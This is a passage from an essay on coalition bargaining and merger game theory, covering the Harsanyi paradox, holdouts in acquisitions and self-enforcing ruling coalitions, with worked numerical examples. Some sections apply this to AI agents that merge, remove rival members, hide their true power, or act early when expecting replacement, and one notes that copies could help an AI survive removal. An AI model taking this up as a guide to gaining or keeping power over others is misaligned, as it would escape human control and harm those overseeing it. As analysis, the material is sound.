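Suppose three agents can share a dollar if they all agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. If they bargain as three equals, each gets a third. If two of them merge beforehand and bargain with the third as one party, the two parties split the dollar equally, so the merged agents get a quarter each and the third agent gets half. This is the joint-bargaining paradox, or Harsanyi paradox, after the game theorist John Harsanyi. The merged agents lose because they now have one claim on the dollar instead of two, even though merging might be expected to make them stronger.

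The running example with P = 20 and o = 10 has the same structure, because the first merger earns nothing extra and doesn't affect C. Under the equal split, C ends with 19 and A and B with 14.5 each. A and B have therefore exploited themselves in the weak sense, and C has gained 3 by not merging.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, argues that the paradox comes from the bargaining rules. In his model, members of a coalition keep their own chances to make proposals, and forming a coalition is no longer a disadvantage in the example he studies. The same change removes the loss in the running example, where everyone gets 16 if the pair counts as two bargainers.

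Agents that act together through a shared plan could still bargain as separate parties. The others seem to have less reason to treat a joint successor as two parties, because it is a single agent with a single goal. By the reasoning behind the equal split, the successor gets half of the gain, regardless of which agents it came from.

Merging can also strengthen agents' bargaining position, even when they operate in separate markets. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, consider two cable television operators in separate towns, each bargaining with its local broadcaster over the right to carry the broadcaster's signal. If the operators merge, the merged firm negotiates with both broadcasters at the same time and treats the expected result of one negotiation as given when it conducts the other. This gives it more to fall back on, so it can bargain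 more boldly. The two owners can also share the risk that talks break down, which makes each less afraid of it.

Chae and Heidhues show that merging benefits the operators if their preferences meet certain conditions. Unlike in the dollar example, the operators face two opponents and divide two separate prizes. The paradox is most likely to apply when all the agents must agree to a single deal and the merged agents lose some of their say in it.

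### Why every agent may wait for the others

When the merger also helps the outsider, letting the pair bargain as two parties is no longer enough to make up for its members' loss. Suppose P = 28 and o = 16 in the running example. While C is outside, A and B each earn 14, up from 10, but C earns 16 without doing anything. When C joins, it gets (48 + 16 − 28)/2 = 18, and A and B get 15 each. If the pair instead bargains as two parties and takes two thirds of the remaining gain, C still gets 17.3 and A and B get 15.3 each.

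With the same P but o = 4, C ended with 12 and the others with 18 each, so changing only the outsider's earnings can reverse the ranking.

Under the equal split, the threshold is again P − o = 16. Above it, early members do better than the late joiner, and agents race to merge. *Why Mergers Reduce Profits and Raise Share Prices* (Fridolfsson and Stennek, 2004) describes firms that merge to keep their partner from merging with a rival. Such a merger may reduce the firms' profits and still raise their share prices, because investors no longer fear that the firms will be left outside. When P − o is below 16, each agent wants the other two to merge first, and all three may wait.

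A small waiting game shows how costly this can be. In each period, A, B and C simultaneously decide whether to declare themselves ready to merge. If all three are ready, they merge for 16 each. If exactly two are ready, they merge and get 15 each, and the third joins for 18. If fewer than two are ready, everyone earns 10 and they choose again in the next period. All amounts are earnings per period, and each agent discounts the next period by a factor of 0.99.

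Suppose each agent is ready with probability p, and let D be the value to an agent of reaching a period in which nobody merges. The two choices are then worth:

- ready: 16p² + 30p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²D
- wait: 18p² + (1 − p²)D

An agent randomises only if the two are equal, which requires D = 15 − p/(1 − p). D must also equal 10 for one period plus the discounted value of playing on. Together, these conditions give p of about one eighth. The chance that at least two agents are ready in a given period is about 4%, so the first merger takes about 23 periods on average. Each agent can expect the equivalent of about 14.9 per period, which is less than the 16 they would get by merging immediately and slightly less than the 15 that the early members get.

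(There is also an equilibrium in which nobody is ever ready, since an agent that is ready alone has nobody to merge with.)

If the agents discount each period by 0.9 instead, each is ready about 37% of the time and the first merger takes about three periods. They still expect about 14.9, because patient agents wait longer and lose about the same share of the gain to delay.

The delay happens because the agents don't know who will give in. If C could convince the others that it never will, A and B would merge immediately, since 15 each from now on is better than 10 now and 15 later. C would then get its 18 without delay. In Bloch's game, firm 1 can do this, so the cartel forms at once.

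Montero (2022), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studies a game with randomly chosen proposers. As in Bloch's game, a coalition is final once formed, and an agent can choose to remain alone. She proves that agents agree without delay if every coalition earns something and any merger earns its members at least as much as they earned apart.

The public good example meets these conditions. In her game, the agent drawn first can stay out and get 2, and the other two then merge at once. If it proposed a full merger instead, the others would each accept no less than about 0.83, their average payoff from a new draw, leaving it with 1.33. So it stays out, and the agents get 0.5 less in total than they would from a full merger, even though there is no delay. Letting agents commit to staying out can remove the delay, but it doesn't bring about the full merger.

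### Holdouts in company acquisitions

Companies that try to buy up their rivals face the same problem. Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, asked whether competing firms could buy one another until only one remained. In their game, each firm names the prices it would pay for its rivals and the price it would accept for itself. They found that firms can monopolize an industry this way only when it has relatively few firms.

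An example with three identical firms shows why owners hold out. Prokop (2005), in *Monopolization Through Acquisition*, sets the squared margin M to 1, so each firm earns 1/16 per period when there are three firms, 1/9 when there are two, and 1/4 as a monopoly. Suppose one firm tries to buy the other two at once. If one owner is going to sell, the other can refuse and earn 1/9. To be sure of getting both, the buyer would have to offer each of them 1/9, which would leave it with 1/4 − 2/9 = 1/36, less than the 1/16 it earns without buying either.

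The buyer could do better by paying one owner 1/16 and then the other 1/9. Ignoring the time between the purchases, it would keep 11/144, more than 1/16 (9/144). In a later paper, Kamien and Zang showed that a single bidder could take over an industry of three firms in this way, though not a larger one. Prokop doubts the underlying assumption that one of two identical owners agrees to sell first for less than the other will get by waiting.

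Prokop therefore lets each owner decide at random whether to sell. At an interest rate of 5%, each owner accepts the buyer's best offer with a probability of about 21%, so the chance that at least one sells is 37%. If exactly one sells, the buyer acquires the last firm in the next period at the higher price. The buyer's expected profit from the whole attempt is about 4.2% of its firm's initial value.

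In that calculation, the buyer cannot bid again if both owners refuse. When Prokop allows it to keep bidding, its expected profit drops to about a third of 1%, because owners are less willing to sell when they can refuse today and get another offer tomorrow. Prokop concludes that a market with three or more firms is protected against a single buyer. But the buyer's expected profit is still slightly positive in the three-firm case, so the conclusion holds there only if making the deals has some cost.

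*Mergers under Entry* disputes how far Kamien and Zang's limit extends. Its model lets one merger lead to others later, whereas Kamien and Zang allow only one round of buying. Mergers that harm welfare can then arise in industries with many firms, because a firm may accept a poor merger now for what it expects to follow.

There is also some evidence that people hold out in practice. Lindqvist and Stennek (2005), in *The Insiders' Dilemma*, tested in a laboratory experiment whether profitable mergers can fail because each firm would earn even more as the outsider, and their data support this explanation. Some mergers also failed even though the theory predicted them, because they required an unequal split of the gain. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a dislike of unfair deals rather than a wish to stay outside.

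### Paying agents to merge

An outsider that gains from a merger can pay the other agents to merge. In the case with P = 28 and o = 16, C gets 18 if A and B merge immediately but can expect only 14.9 in the waiting game, so it would pay up to about 3 to end the wait. If it promises A and B 1 each, all three end up with 16, and no agent has a reason to prefer one place in the order to another. The promise must be binding, because once A and B have merged, C would rather keep its 18.

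A coalition can also divide its earnings so that nobody wants to leave. Under the rule in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules* (Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi, 2012), each member first receives its free-rider claim, which is what it would earn if it alone left and the others stayed together. The coalition then divides whatever remains, for example equally.

Suppose three unequal agents earn 48 in a full merger, and their free-rider claims are 10, 12 and 20. If they split the 48 equally, each gets 16 and the third agent leaves. The rule instead gives each agent its claim, which uses 42, and splits the remaining 6 equally. The agents then get 12, 14 and 22, and all of them want to stay. Eyckmans and colleagues prove that when externalities are positive, the rule stabilises the coalition that creates the most total value among those that can cover their members' claims.

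No sharing rule can meet every member's claim if the claims add up to more than the coalition earns. In the public good example, three claims of 2 add up to 6, but the full merger earns 3. With ten firms, the claims on a full merger are M/9 each, or 10M/9 in total, which is more than four times the M/4 it earns.

Bloch's cartel of nine fails this test too. If one member left and the other eight stayed together, the leaver would earn M/16. Nine such claims total 9M/16, far more than the M/9 that the cartel earns. Bloch's nine stay together because each predicts that if it refused to join, the other eight would not merge. Eyckmans and colleagues assume that the eight would merge, so the two approaches give different results for the same cartel.

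In the running example, P = 28 and o = 16. If an agent that leaves must stay outside, the three claims of 16 add up to 48, which the full merger can just cover. If the agent can come back later and bargain for 18, the claims rise to 54, which is more than the full merger can cover.

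## The view that a winning coalition turns on its own members

The divisions worked out so far assume that coalition members keep to the shares they agreed on. If nobody can enforce the agreement, members who are strong enough may remove the others and take their shares once the coalition has no rivals left. Founders are as exposed as latecomers, because joining first gives an agent no power to resist.

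Suppose that A, B, C and a fourth agent D have nearly equal power. They form a coalition that earns 64, or 16 each, and would still earn 64 with fewer members. Any three of them can overpower the fourth and would then get about 21 each. Even if A founded the coalition, B, C and D can remove A.

Two of the remaining three would not then remove the third, because a pair is not safe either. The slightly stronger agent would get rid of its partner and keep all 64. The weaker agent can foresee this, and it prefers 21 to nothing, so it won't join. Three agents that don't trust one another can therefore be safe together, while four cannot.

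### Coalitions without promises

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) turned this reasoning into a model of politics where institutions cannot enforce deals. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. Any group with more than a set share α of a coalition's power, where α is at least one half, can remove the rest. Removed agents get nothing and never return. No agent can make a binding promise not to join a later removal. When the removals stop, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their powers.

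The agents bargain over who stays. An agent chosen at random proposes a group of survivors, and the members of that group vote on it, while everyone outside it counts as voting no. If the agents in favour have enough power, everyone outside the group is eliminated and the survivors start again. If no proposal passes, the coalition stays as it is and divides the prize.

A self-enforcing coalition, or a stable one for short, is a coalition in which no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members. A subgroup is willing only if it would be stable itself, since otherwise some of its members would be helping to bring about their own removal. The definition therefore refers to itself, and the way to apply it is to start with the smallest coalitions and work upwards:

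1. A single agent is always stable.
2. For a coalition of two, then three, and so on, look for smaller groups inside it that are stable and hold more than the share α of its power.
3. If there are none, the coalition is stable and nobody goes.
4. If there are some, the one with the least total power removes everyone else and becomes the final ruling coalition.

Among the stable groups strong enough to take over, the one with the least total power wins, because a member's share is its own power divided by the group's total. Each of its members gets more there than in any other such group, and together they have the power to insist on it. Except when powers are exactly tied, the procedure selects a single group, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that farsighted agents reach it in at most one round of removals.

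### Why it can be dangerous to be strong

Let α be one half, and name each agent after its power, so that agent 3 has power 3. Two unequal agents never form a stable pair, because the stronger one holds more than half of their combined power. Agents 3, 4 and 5 are stable together, because none has more than half of the total of 12 and no pair would last. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the first version of the paper, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin concluded that three-person juntas or councils should be more common than two-person ones.

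With four agents, it is enough to check the groups of three, since no pair is stable and no single agent has a majority in either of these examples:

| Coalition | Group of three | Group's total power | Can its strongest member remove the other two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | No |
| | 3, 4, 10 | 17 | Yes |
| | 3, 5, 10 | 18 | Yes |
| | 4, 5, 10 | 19 | Yes |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 2, 4, 7 | 13 | Yes |
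| | 2, 4, 10 | 16 | Yes |
| | 2, 7, 10 | 19 | Yes |
| | 4, 7, 10 | 21 | No |

In the coalition of agents with power 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker agents have 12 of the 22 units of power, so they remove agent 10. Their shares of the prize rise from 14%, 18% and 23% to 25%, 33% and 42%. Agent 10 cannot save itself by offering one or two of them a better deal. They have no reason to believe its offers, because it would be strong enough to take everything in any smaller group that included it.

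In the coalition of agents 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest agents remove agent 2. Agents 7 and 10 could remove agent 4 as well, but agent 7 won't agree because agent 10 would then remove it. Agents 4 and 7 together outweigh agent 10, so each needs the other for protection. Agent 2 is too weak to replace either of them.

To see how an agent's own power affects its chances, put agents 3, 4 and 5 with a fourth agent whose power is x:

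| x | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Agents 3, 4 and 5 remove the fourth agent |
| Between 1 and 5 | The fourth agent and agents 3 and 4 remove agent 5 |
| Between 5 and 12 | Agents 3, 4 and 5 remove the fourth agent |
| Above 12 | The fourth agent removes everyone else |

An agent with power 10 would do better with power 4.9, which would give it 41% of the prize instead of nothing. Agent 5 would then have the same reason to weaken itself. In a follow-up on juntas, the same three economists found that members may try to reduce their own power to stay in the ruling coalition.

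Four agents can be safe together if their powers are unequal enough. With powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10, no agent has a majority of the total, and in every group of three the strongest member could remove the other two. Since no group of three is sure to last, no agent tries to remove another.

### Five agents who are safe until one dies

The same thing happens with 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Agent 20 has less than half of the total power of 42, so it cannot act alone. Any smaller group that includes agent 20 would leave it in sole control, so nobody will help it remove anyone. The other four have 22 between them and could remove agent 20, but agents 3, 4 and 5 would then remove agent 10. Agent 10 therefore refuses, and the other three don't have enough power without it, so all five stay.

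If agent 20 dies, the other three remove agent 10, which is why agent 10 would not agree to remove agent 20. If any of the other four dies instead, agent 20 has more than half of the remaining power and removes the rest. The five have made no promises to each other, but they are safe as long as all of them survive.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, later found the same pattern in a more general model. An arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that enough of its members would prefer are unstable.

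### Coalitions of 1, 3, 7 or 15

When all agents have nearly the same power, whether a group is stable depends on its size. Three agents are stable because a pair that removed the third would not last. Four, five or six are not, because three of them can take over and will then be stable. Six agents can split into two groups of three, and unless the two are exactly tied, one has slightly more than half of the power. Seven agents are stable because three have too little power to remove the other four, and a group of four, five or six would not last.

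The stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, each one more than twice the one before. If a coalition of seven added an eighth member, it would no longer be safe, and the seven weakest would remove the strongest. A coalition of fourteen would lose about half its members, but adding a fifteenth would make them all safe.

The pattern depends on small differences in power. In their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026, first circulated in 2020), Egorov and Sonin work out the case where members have exactly equal power. Two agents can then be safe because neither has more than half of the power, and the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Eight of fifteen exactly equal members would therefore remove the other seven, but if their powers differ slightly, all fifteen are safe. Differences too small to measure could therefore decide whether seven of the fifteen are removed.

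### Why a higher threshold can protect fewer agents

Requiring more power for a removal might seem to make everyone safer. But a higher threshold also protects the members of a small group from one another, which makes it safer for them to remove the rest. Take three agents with powers 10, 11 and 12:

| Share of power that a removal requires | Result |
|---|---|
| More than one half | All three are safe |
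| More than 60% | Agents 10 and 11 remove agent 12 |
| More than two thirds | Agents 11 and 12 remove agent 10 |
| More than 70% | All three are safe |

When a removal takes only a simple majority, agent 10 avoids being left alone with agent 11, which has 52% of their joint power and could remove it. If a removal takes 60%, agent 11 can't do that, so the two can safely remove agent 12 with their 64% of the three agents' power. At two thirds, only agents 11 and 12 together have enough power, so they remove agent 10 instead. At 70%, no pair has enough.

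If removing members requires more than two thirds of the coalition's power, groups of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 nearly equal agents are safe. A coalition of fifteen, which is safe under simple majority rule, would lose four members.

### Stalin's Politburo

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the struggle to succeed Joseph Stalin. As Egorov and Sonin retell it, the five agents are Stalin with power 20, the security chief Lavrenty Beria with 10, and Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin with 3, 4 and 5. In the model, all five are safe while Stalin lives, but after his death the three weakest remove Beria. Historically, Stalin died in March 1953, and his successors arrested Beria in June and executed him that December.

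The example explains why Beria's colleagues, who may have feared him for years, did not remove him while Stalin was alive. Removing him would have left them exposed to Stalin. It also explains why three weaker men could trust one another enough to act against Beria.

But nobody measured these powers beforehand, and the result is sensitive to them. With the other four numbers unchanged, all five are safe only if Stalin's power is between 19 and 22. Above 22 he could have removed everyone, and slightly below 19 he and the others would have removed Khrushchev. The example also leaves out other senior figures, such as Molotov and Kaganovich.

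Later events fit the model less well. In the model, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin, with powers 3, 4 and 5, are safe from one another. But Malenkov lost the premiership in 1955, and Khrushchev took it over from Bulganin in 1958. Khrushchev, the weakest of the three in the example, became the leader of the country. Their powers must have changed, but in the model they are fixed.

Some independent evidence supports treating Stalin as less than all-powerful. Egorov and Sonin cite historians of his last decade in power who concluded that even he had to build a temporary coalition before he could act. They also cite studies of African governments, which found that ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. These findings fit a model in which large coalitions can last, but rulers might also include many groups for other reasons, such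 as preventing revolts.

### Whether a junta ends in one-person rule

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that a junta will tend to shrink until one member rules alone. A follow-up paper on the model studies this argument with an infinite number of periods, so that the agents have to weigh the present against the future. In this version, Tullock's reasoning holds if the members are impatient enough. Patient members foresee where the process leads and refuse to start it.

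A simple version shows how much patience this takes. Suppose that agents 3, 4 and 5 divide a prize of 1 every period, that each agent discounts the next period by a factor δ, and that at most one removal can happen per period. If agent 3 does nothing, it gets a quarter of the prize every period, which is worth 1/(4(1 − δ)). If it helps agent 4 remove agent 5, it gets 3/7 of the prize once and then nothing, because agent 4 removes it next. The betrayal pays if

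3/7 > 1/(4(1 − δ)), or in other words δ < 5/12, about 0.42.

Below that value, agent 4 ends up ruling alone, although it wasn't the strongest at first. Agent 4 is harder to tempt. It would help agent 5 against agent 3 only if δ were below 0.25, because its one-period gain in share would be smaller.

A discount factor of 0.42 can represent extreme impatience, but it can also represent the chance that an agent will still exist in the next period. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it soon might accept a short-lived gain that a more secure agent would refuse. The length of a period also matters, because if agent 4 could remove agent 3 immediately after they had dealt with agent 5, agent 3 would gain nothing from helping. The coalition is therefore safest when all its members know that they could turn on each other very quickly.

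The follow-up also compares juntas with democracies, where institutions make agreements binding. With binding agreements, agents form the weakest coalition that can win, so the ruling coalition is never larger than it would be without them. Among agents 3, 4 and 5, agents 3 and 4 would promise to divide the prize 3 to 4 and shut out agent 5. Without binding agreements, agent 3 can't trust agent 4 to keep that promise, so all three stay.

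### New members, growing powers and rivals that return

In the 2008 model, no agents join or grow stronger, so it does not cover what happens if a coalition of agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 can admit a new member with power 4.5. Agents 3 and 4 would want to admit it, because they and the newcomer could then remove agent 5. Their shares would rise slightly, from 25% to 26% and from 33% to 35%. An early member can lose its place to a late joiner because the late joiner is a little weaker.

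If the new member's power were 13, all three would refuse it, however much it could add to the coalition's earnings, because it would hold more than half of the total power and could remove them all. Acemoglu and colleagues found this obstacle to be common in their later model, where groups often resist changes that would make everyone better off because of the further changes that would follow.

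Egorov and Sonin give the example of an autocrat who might share some power with the middle class. The autocrat would prefer limited reform to the status quo, but the middle class would use its new power to introduce full democracy. If the autocrat gets 10 per period under the status quo, 16 under limited reform and 4 under full democracy, then reform gives the autocrat 16 for one period and 4 in every later one. This is better than the status quo only if the autocrat's discount factor is below one half. A more patient autocrat therefore rejects limited reform, even though both sides would prefer it to the status quo if it could last.

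Members' power can also grow inside a coalition. Egorov and Sonin describe a ruling party in which the faction that supplies the leader becomes stronger every period. Suppose three factions begin with power 3, 4 and 5, and the leader comes from the strongest. If that faction gains 1 per period, it has 7 after two periods, as much as the other two combined, and one more period would give it a majority. The others therefore vote to replace the leader before that happens. If they need a strict majority, they have to act one period sooner, while the leader's faction has 6. They choose the next leader from the smallest faction because it will take longest to become dangerous. Egorov and Sonin suggest that a similar mechanism could explain regular changes of leader in the Chinese Communist Party after Mao and in Mexico's long-ruling PRI.

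The remedy works only if the others can see the danger coming. If the leader's faction gained 3 per period, it would go from 5 to 8 in one step, and the other two would have to act immediately. If they did not know how fast it was growing, they would probably act too late. The same applies to an AI whose abilities improve in large jumps.

The remaining assumption is that losers never come back. In another of their examples, Egorov and Sonin let the winner of a power struggle decide whether to execute the loser or spare him. A spared rival returns as a challenger, so execution gives the winner a period of safety. But a ruler who has executed rivals is more likely to be executed when he falls, because the next winner fears what he would do if he returned to power. The result can be peaceful, with two rivals replacing each other from time to time, or bloody, with every loser executed. AI agents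 might be difficult to remove permanently, since a copy could survive elsewhere. That would give members of a coalition some reason to treat one another mildly, but also a reason to find and delete the copies.

### When the members are AI agents

Members can turn on one another only while they have separate resources and separate goals. AIs that have agreed to act together but keep their own computers, money or access to weapons would be in this position. If A and B have built a joint successor, handed over everything they own and shut down, neither is left to turn on the other. The successor has no reason to drop A's goal, because it values the compromise itself. The danger is greatest before the transfer is complete.

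Suppose A, B and C have nearly equal power, and C hands over its resources first. If the successor can already defend itself and acts on the agreed compromise, it takes C's place as a third party, and nobody can safely turn on anyone else. If the successor cannot act yet, only A and B have power left, and the stronger of the two can take everything. To avoid this, the agents would need to transfer their resources at the same moment or hand them to a successor that is already working.

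Mergers also change who is safe among the agents that have not merged. In the earlier example of agents 3, 4, 5 and 10, nobody would join agent 10 because it could not promise to spare them. If agent 10 can offer agent 3 a real merger, their successor will have 13 of the 22 units of power and can remove agents 4 and 5. Agent 3 could expect a quarter of the prize if it sided with agents 4 and 5, so it would be tempted by a merger whose successor gave agent 3's goals a weight of 30%. Agents 4 and 5 can make counter-offers, which brings back the instability of the nomination game.

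Merging can also leave agents worse off. If agents 3 and 4 merged first, the three resulting agents would have powers 7, 5 and 10, and all would be safe. The merged agent would get 7/22 of the prize, or 32%. As separate agents, 3 and 4 would have joined agent 5 to remove agent 10 and received 58% between them.

The agents may also misjudge one another's power. Suppose that agents 3, 4 and 5 remove agent 10, and agent 5 then turns out to have had a power of 8. It has more than half of the remaining power and removes both of its partners. Helping to remove agent 10 is better for agents 3 and 4 than keeping the coalition of four only if they think the chance of such a deception is below about 49%. This gives strong agents a reason to look weaker than they are, and weak agents a reason to insist on inspections before they turn on anyone. Even AIs that can read each other's code may not know what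 other resources each controls.

The model assumes that removing a member destroys none of the prize, which matters most for weak agents. When agents 3, 4 and 5 remove agent 10, each of their shares grows by a factor of 22/12, so they gain even if the fight destroys up to 45% of the prize. When agents 4, 7 and 10 remove agent 2, their shares grow by a factor of only 23/21, so a loss of 9% of the prize would be enough to deter them. If fighting between AIs is destructive, small members may be safer than the basic model implies.

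A fixed prize also means that nobody's contribution matters. In the running example, A and B get 32 of the 48 that a full merger earns. If removing C meant going back to P = 30, they would lose. They would gain only if they could take over what C contributed and use it without C. That is easier with computing power than with a skill only C has, unless A and B can copy the skill.

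## The view that bargaining brings every agent into the merger

Suppose a pair earns 28 and the agent outside it earns 10, for a total of 38, while a full merger would earn 48. Many ways of dividing the extra 10 would make all three better off. If deals are easy to make and nobody can break them, the pair and the outsider should keep bargaining until they agree on one.

Economists call this argument the Coase theorem. As Ray (2006) states it in *Binding Agreements II*, negotiations end in an efficient outcome, one that leaves no further gain for everyone to share, and bargaining power affects only how the parties divide the total.

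The argument challenges the views in the earlier sections. In Bloch's market of ten firms, the cartel of nine and the outsider together earn 2M/9, while a full merger would earn M/4. They miss that gain only because coalitions in his game are final. But the Coase theorem doesn't guarantee anyone a fair share, so agents can still be exploited even when bargaining eliminates waste.

### When all the agents merge at once

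In the running example with no externality, C earns 10 whether or not A and B merge. Suppose deals are final, a random draw picks who makes each offer, and delay barely reduces payoffs. If everyone expects a full merger, each agent expects to earn 16.

Suppose a pair earns P = 28 and A makes the first offer. A could leave C out and propose a pair to B. But B can refuse and expect 16 from the next round, so A would have to give B 16 and would keep only 12, which is less than A gets from the full merger. If P is 34, B still accepts 16, and A keeps 18. The full merger then does not form, because whichever agent makes the first offer prefers to leave another out.

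The same reasoning works for any number of agents. If n agents can earn V together, each expects V/n. A proposer that forms a smaller coalition of s agents earning v pays the others (s − 1)V/n and keeps the rest, which is more than V/n whenever v/s is more than V/n. So the agents all merge at once only if no smaller coalition earns more per member. In the running example, the full merger earns 16 per member, while a pair earns 14 per member when P is 28 and 17 when P is 34. The pair earns more per member whenever P is above 32.

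Okada proved in 1996 that this condition is necessary and sufficient when agents are patient and each proposer is drawn at random, and he restates the proof in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (2000). Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues had found the same in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (1993) for a game in which whoever refuses an offer makes the next one. Ray and Vohra show that the condition is necessary under every rule between these two, as long as an agent that refuses has some chance of proposing next.

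For identical agents, the condition means that an equal split is in the core. When P, the amount a pair can earn alone, is 28, a split of 16 each gives every pair 32. *Coalitional Bargaining Games with Random Proposers* adds that if identical agents have a nonempty core, the full merger is the only equilibrium that treats them alike, however patient they are. In this case no pair has a reason to merge first, C gets its 16, and the view that nobody loses is correct.

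### Who misses out when the condition fails

When P is 34, two agents merge and the third still earns 10. If whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, the merged agents each get 17. If a random draw picks the next proposer, the agent that made the offer keeps 19.3 and its partner gets 14.7. The three agents earn 44 in total, 4 less than they could.

The proposer leaves C out because including it would add 14 to the coalition's earnings but require giving C 14.7. Okada explains that C would refuse an offer of 11, say, even though it has only 10. Until a pair has formed, C can expect 14.7 from a new draw, in which it may be the proposer or the partner.

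The rule for choosing the next proposer matters most when the condition fails only slightly. With P = 33, the pair always forms if the refuser makes the next offer, because half of the pair's value is 16.5 and a third of the full merger's value is 16. With random draws, each agent expects 15, which is exactly what a third member adds, so the proposer is indifferent and in equilibrium proposes the full merger 40% of the time. This agrees with Montero's finding that, for identical agents without externalities, where only one coalition forms, random draws are at least as efficient as letting the refuser propose next.

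Among unequal agents, the full merger can fail to form even when it could be divided so that no group would gain by leaving. Suppose A and B can earn 34 as a pair, but either of them paired with C would earn only 20 in total. Splitting the full merger's earnings 18, 18 and 12 would keep any group from gaining by leaving. Yet A and B earn 17 per member as a pair, against 16 in the full merger, so the condition fails. If whoever refuses an offer makes the next one, C's share can depend on who goes first. If C goes first, it pays A and B about 17 each and keeps 14. If A goes first, it does very slightly better by pairing with B, and C stays at 10. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise found that inefficient coalitions may form for some or all orders of proposers.

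Ray and Vohra attribute the waste to the proposer having to share. In one of their examples, a randomly chosen ringleader picks a coalition, divides a fixed fraction of the coalition's earnings equally among all members, including itself, and keeps the rest. If this rule is applied to the gains in the running example with P = 34, the ringleader chooses the full merger when it has to share no more than four fifths of the gain, and a pair when it has to share more. A ringleader that shares nothing has the strongest reason to include everybody, because it keeps everything they add. It takes 28 and leaves the others with 10 each.

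### A threat to merge and a completed merger

A and B may only be able to threaten to merge while they bargain with C. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) proposes a way to treat such threats. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Vohra and Ray keep this formula for individuals and treat what a group could earn alone as a minimum for the group's combined share, rather than subtracting it before dividing the rest.

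Suppose only A and B can form a profitable pair. With P = 28, the equal split of 16 each already gives them 32, so their threat to merge changes nothing. With P = 34, A and B must get 17 each, which leaves C with 14. If A and B had merged first and then bargained with C as one party, C would have received (48 + 10 − 34)/2 = 12 with P = 34 and 15 with P = 28. On this theory, C loses less, or nothing, if the bargaining takes place before A and B merge.

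### Coalitions that can grow

In the P = 34 case, the pair and C could still gain 4 after the pair has formed. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (Seidmann and Winter, 1998) studies what happens when agents can go back for such gains. If members of a coalition can keep bargaining after they put their agreement into effect, bargaining always ends in the full merger. If they must leave the talks at that point, bargaining may stop at smaller coalitions. Either way, the full merger cannot form in one step when the core is empty. The core is empty at P = 34 because giving every pair at least 34 would take a total of 51, more than the full merger is worth.

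Ray and Vohra explain why an agent that demanded too much at first can join later. Once A and B have a binding agreement, C cannot lure either away without the other's consent. C can no longer hope to pair with just one of them, so it accepts less, and the pair has no reason to leave it out.

Okada's 2000 game works similarly. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition that must include everyone in the existing one. Every member of the proposed coalition must accept, and if anyone refuses, the old agreement stays in force. With n agents and no externalities, the agents reach an efficient coalition within n − 1 rounds.

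The prospect of a second round changes what the agents do in the first. With P = 28 and final deals, everyone merged at once for 16 each. If A and B can merge first and later bargain with C as one party, C gets 15 and they get 16.5 each, so they now prefer to do that. This illustration uses the equal split between two parties and doesn't follow from any of these theorems.

Okada's own three-agent example leads to the same conclusion, with a larger loss for C. In his game, merging doesn't reduce the number of bargainers, as in the earlier case where the pair takes two thirds of the gain. Under his formulas with P = 28, A offers B only 12.7 of the pair's 28. B accepts because A and B will each get another 3.3 when C joins, which brings B to 16, as much as it could expect by refusing. A ends with 18.7 and C with 13.3. Okada calls A's extra payoff a first-mover rent. A gets it by reducing its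 first offer to B by the amount B will gain in the second deal.

| P | Rules | A (first proposer) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Deals are final | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 28 | Coalitions can grow, pair bargains as one | 16.5 | 16.5 | 15 |
| 28 | Coalitions can grow, Okada's game | 18.7 | 16 | 13.3 |
| 34 | Deals are final, refuser proposes next | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| 34 | Coalitions can grow, pair bargains as one | 18 | 18 | 12 |
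| 34 | Coalitions can grow, Okada's game | 20.7 | 16 | 11.3 |

Letting coalitions grow helps C when P is 34, because C would otherwise stay outside for good, but hurts it when P is 28, because A and B then have a reason to leave C out at first. The agents earn 48 in total in all four cases where coalitions can grow, and C is weakly exploited in each. C never earns less than 10, the amount it earns alone, because nothing A and B do can reduce that amount. With an externality, C can earn less. When P was 34 and o was 4, it ended with 9, although the full merger still earned 48.

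A pair that bargains as a single agent gains by merging first only if P is above 26, while in Okada's game any P above 20 is enough. But his game is fair in that every agent expects 16 before the first draw. The inequality comes from who proposes and whom that agent picks.

### Delay and costs can prevent the first step

Merging in two steps means earning less than 48 for a while, so impatient agents may merge all at once instead. Okada gives a formula for how patient agents must be to merge in two steps. In the running example, everyone merges at once if the discount factor per round is at most 0.79 when P is 28, or 0.46 when P is 34. The factor can also represent the chance that talks continue after each round, so a 21% risk of breakdown in each round would be enough to stop a pair earning 28 from merging first.

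C gains little from this. At a discount factor of 0.79, the proposer gets 18.5 in the immediate full merger, and the other two accept 14.7 each because they would do no better by refusing.

Transaction costs have a similar effect. *Costly Binding Agreements*, a working paper, argues that they can restore the best outcome in some situations where more than two agents would miss it by contracting freely. In the running example, a cost could also protect equality. When the pair bargains as one and P is 28, A and B gain only 0.5 each by merging first. If a second round of talks cost each of them 0.6, they would do better to merge with C immediately. Low transaction costs make the full merger more certain, but they also make it easier to exclude someone along the way.

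### When the agents stop short of a full merger

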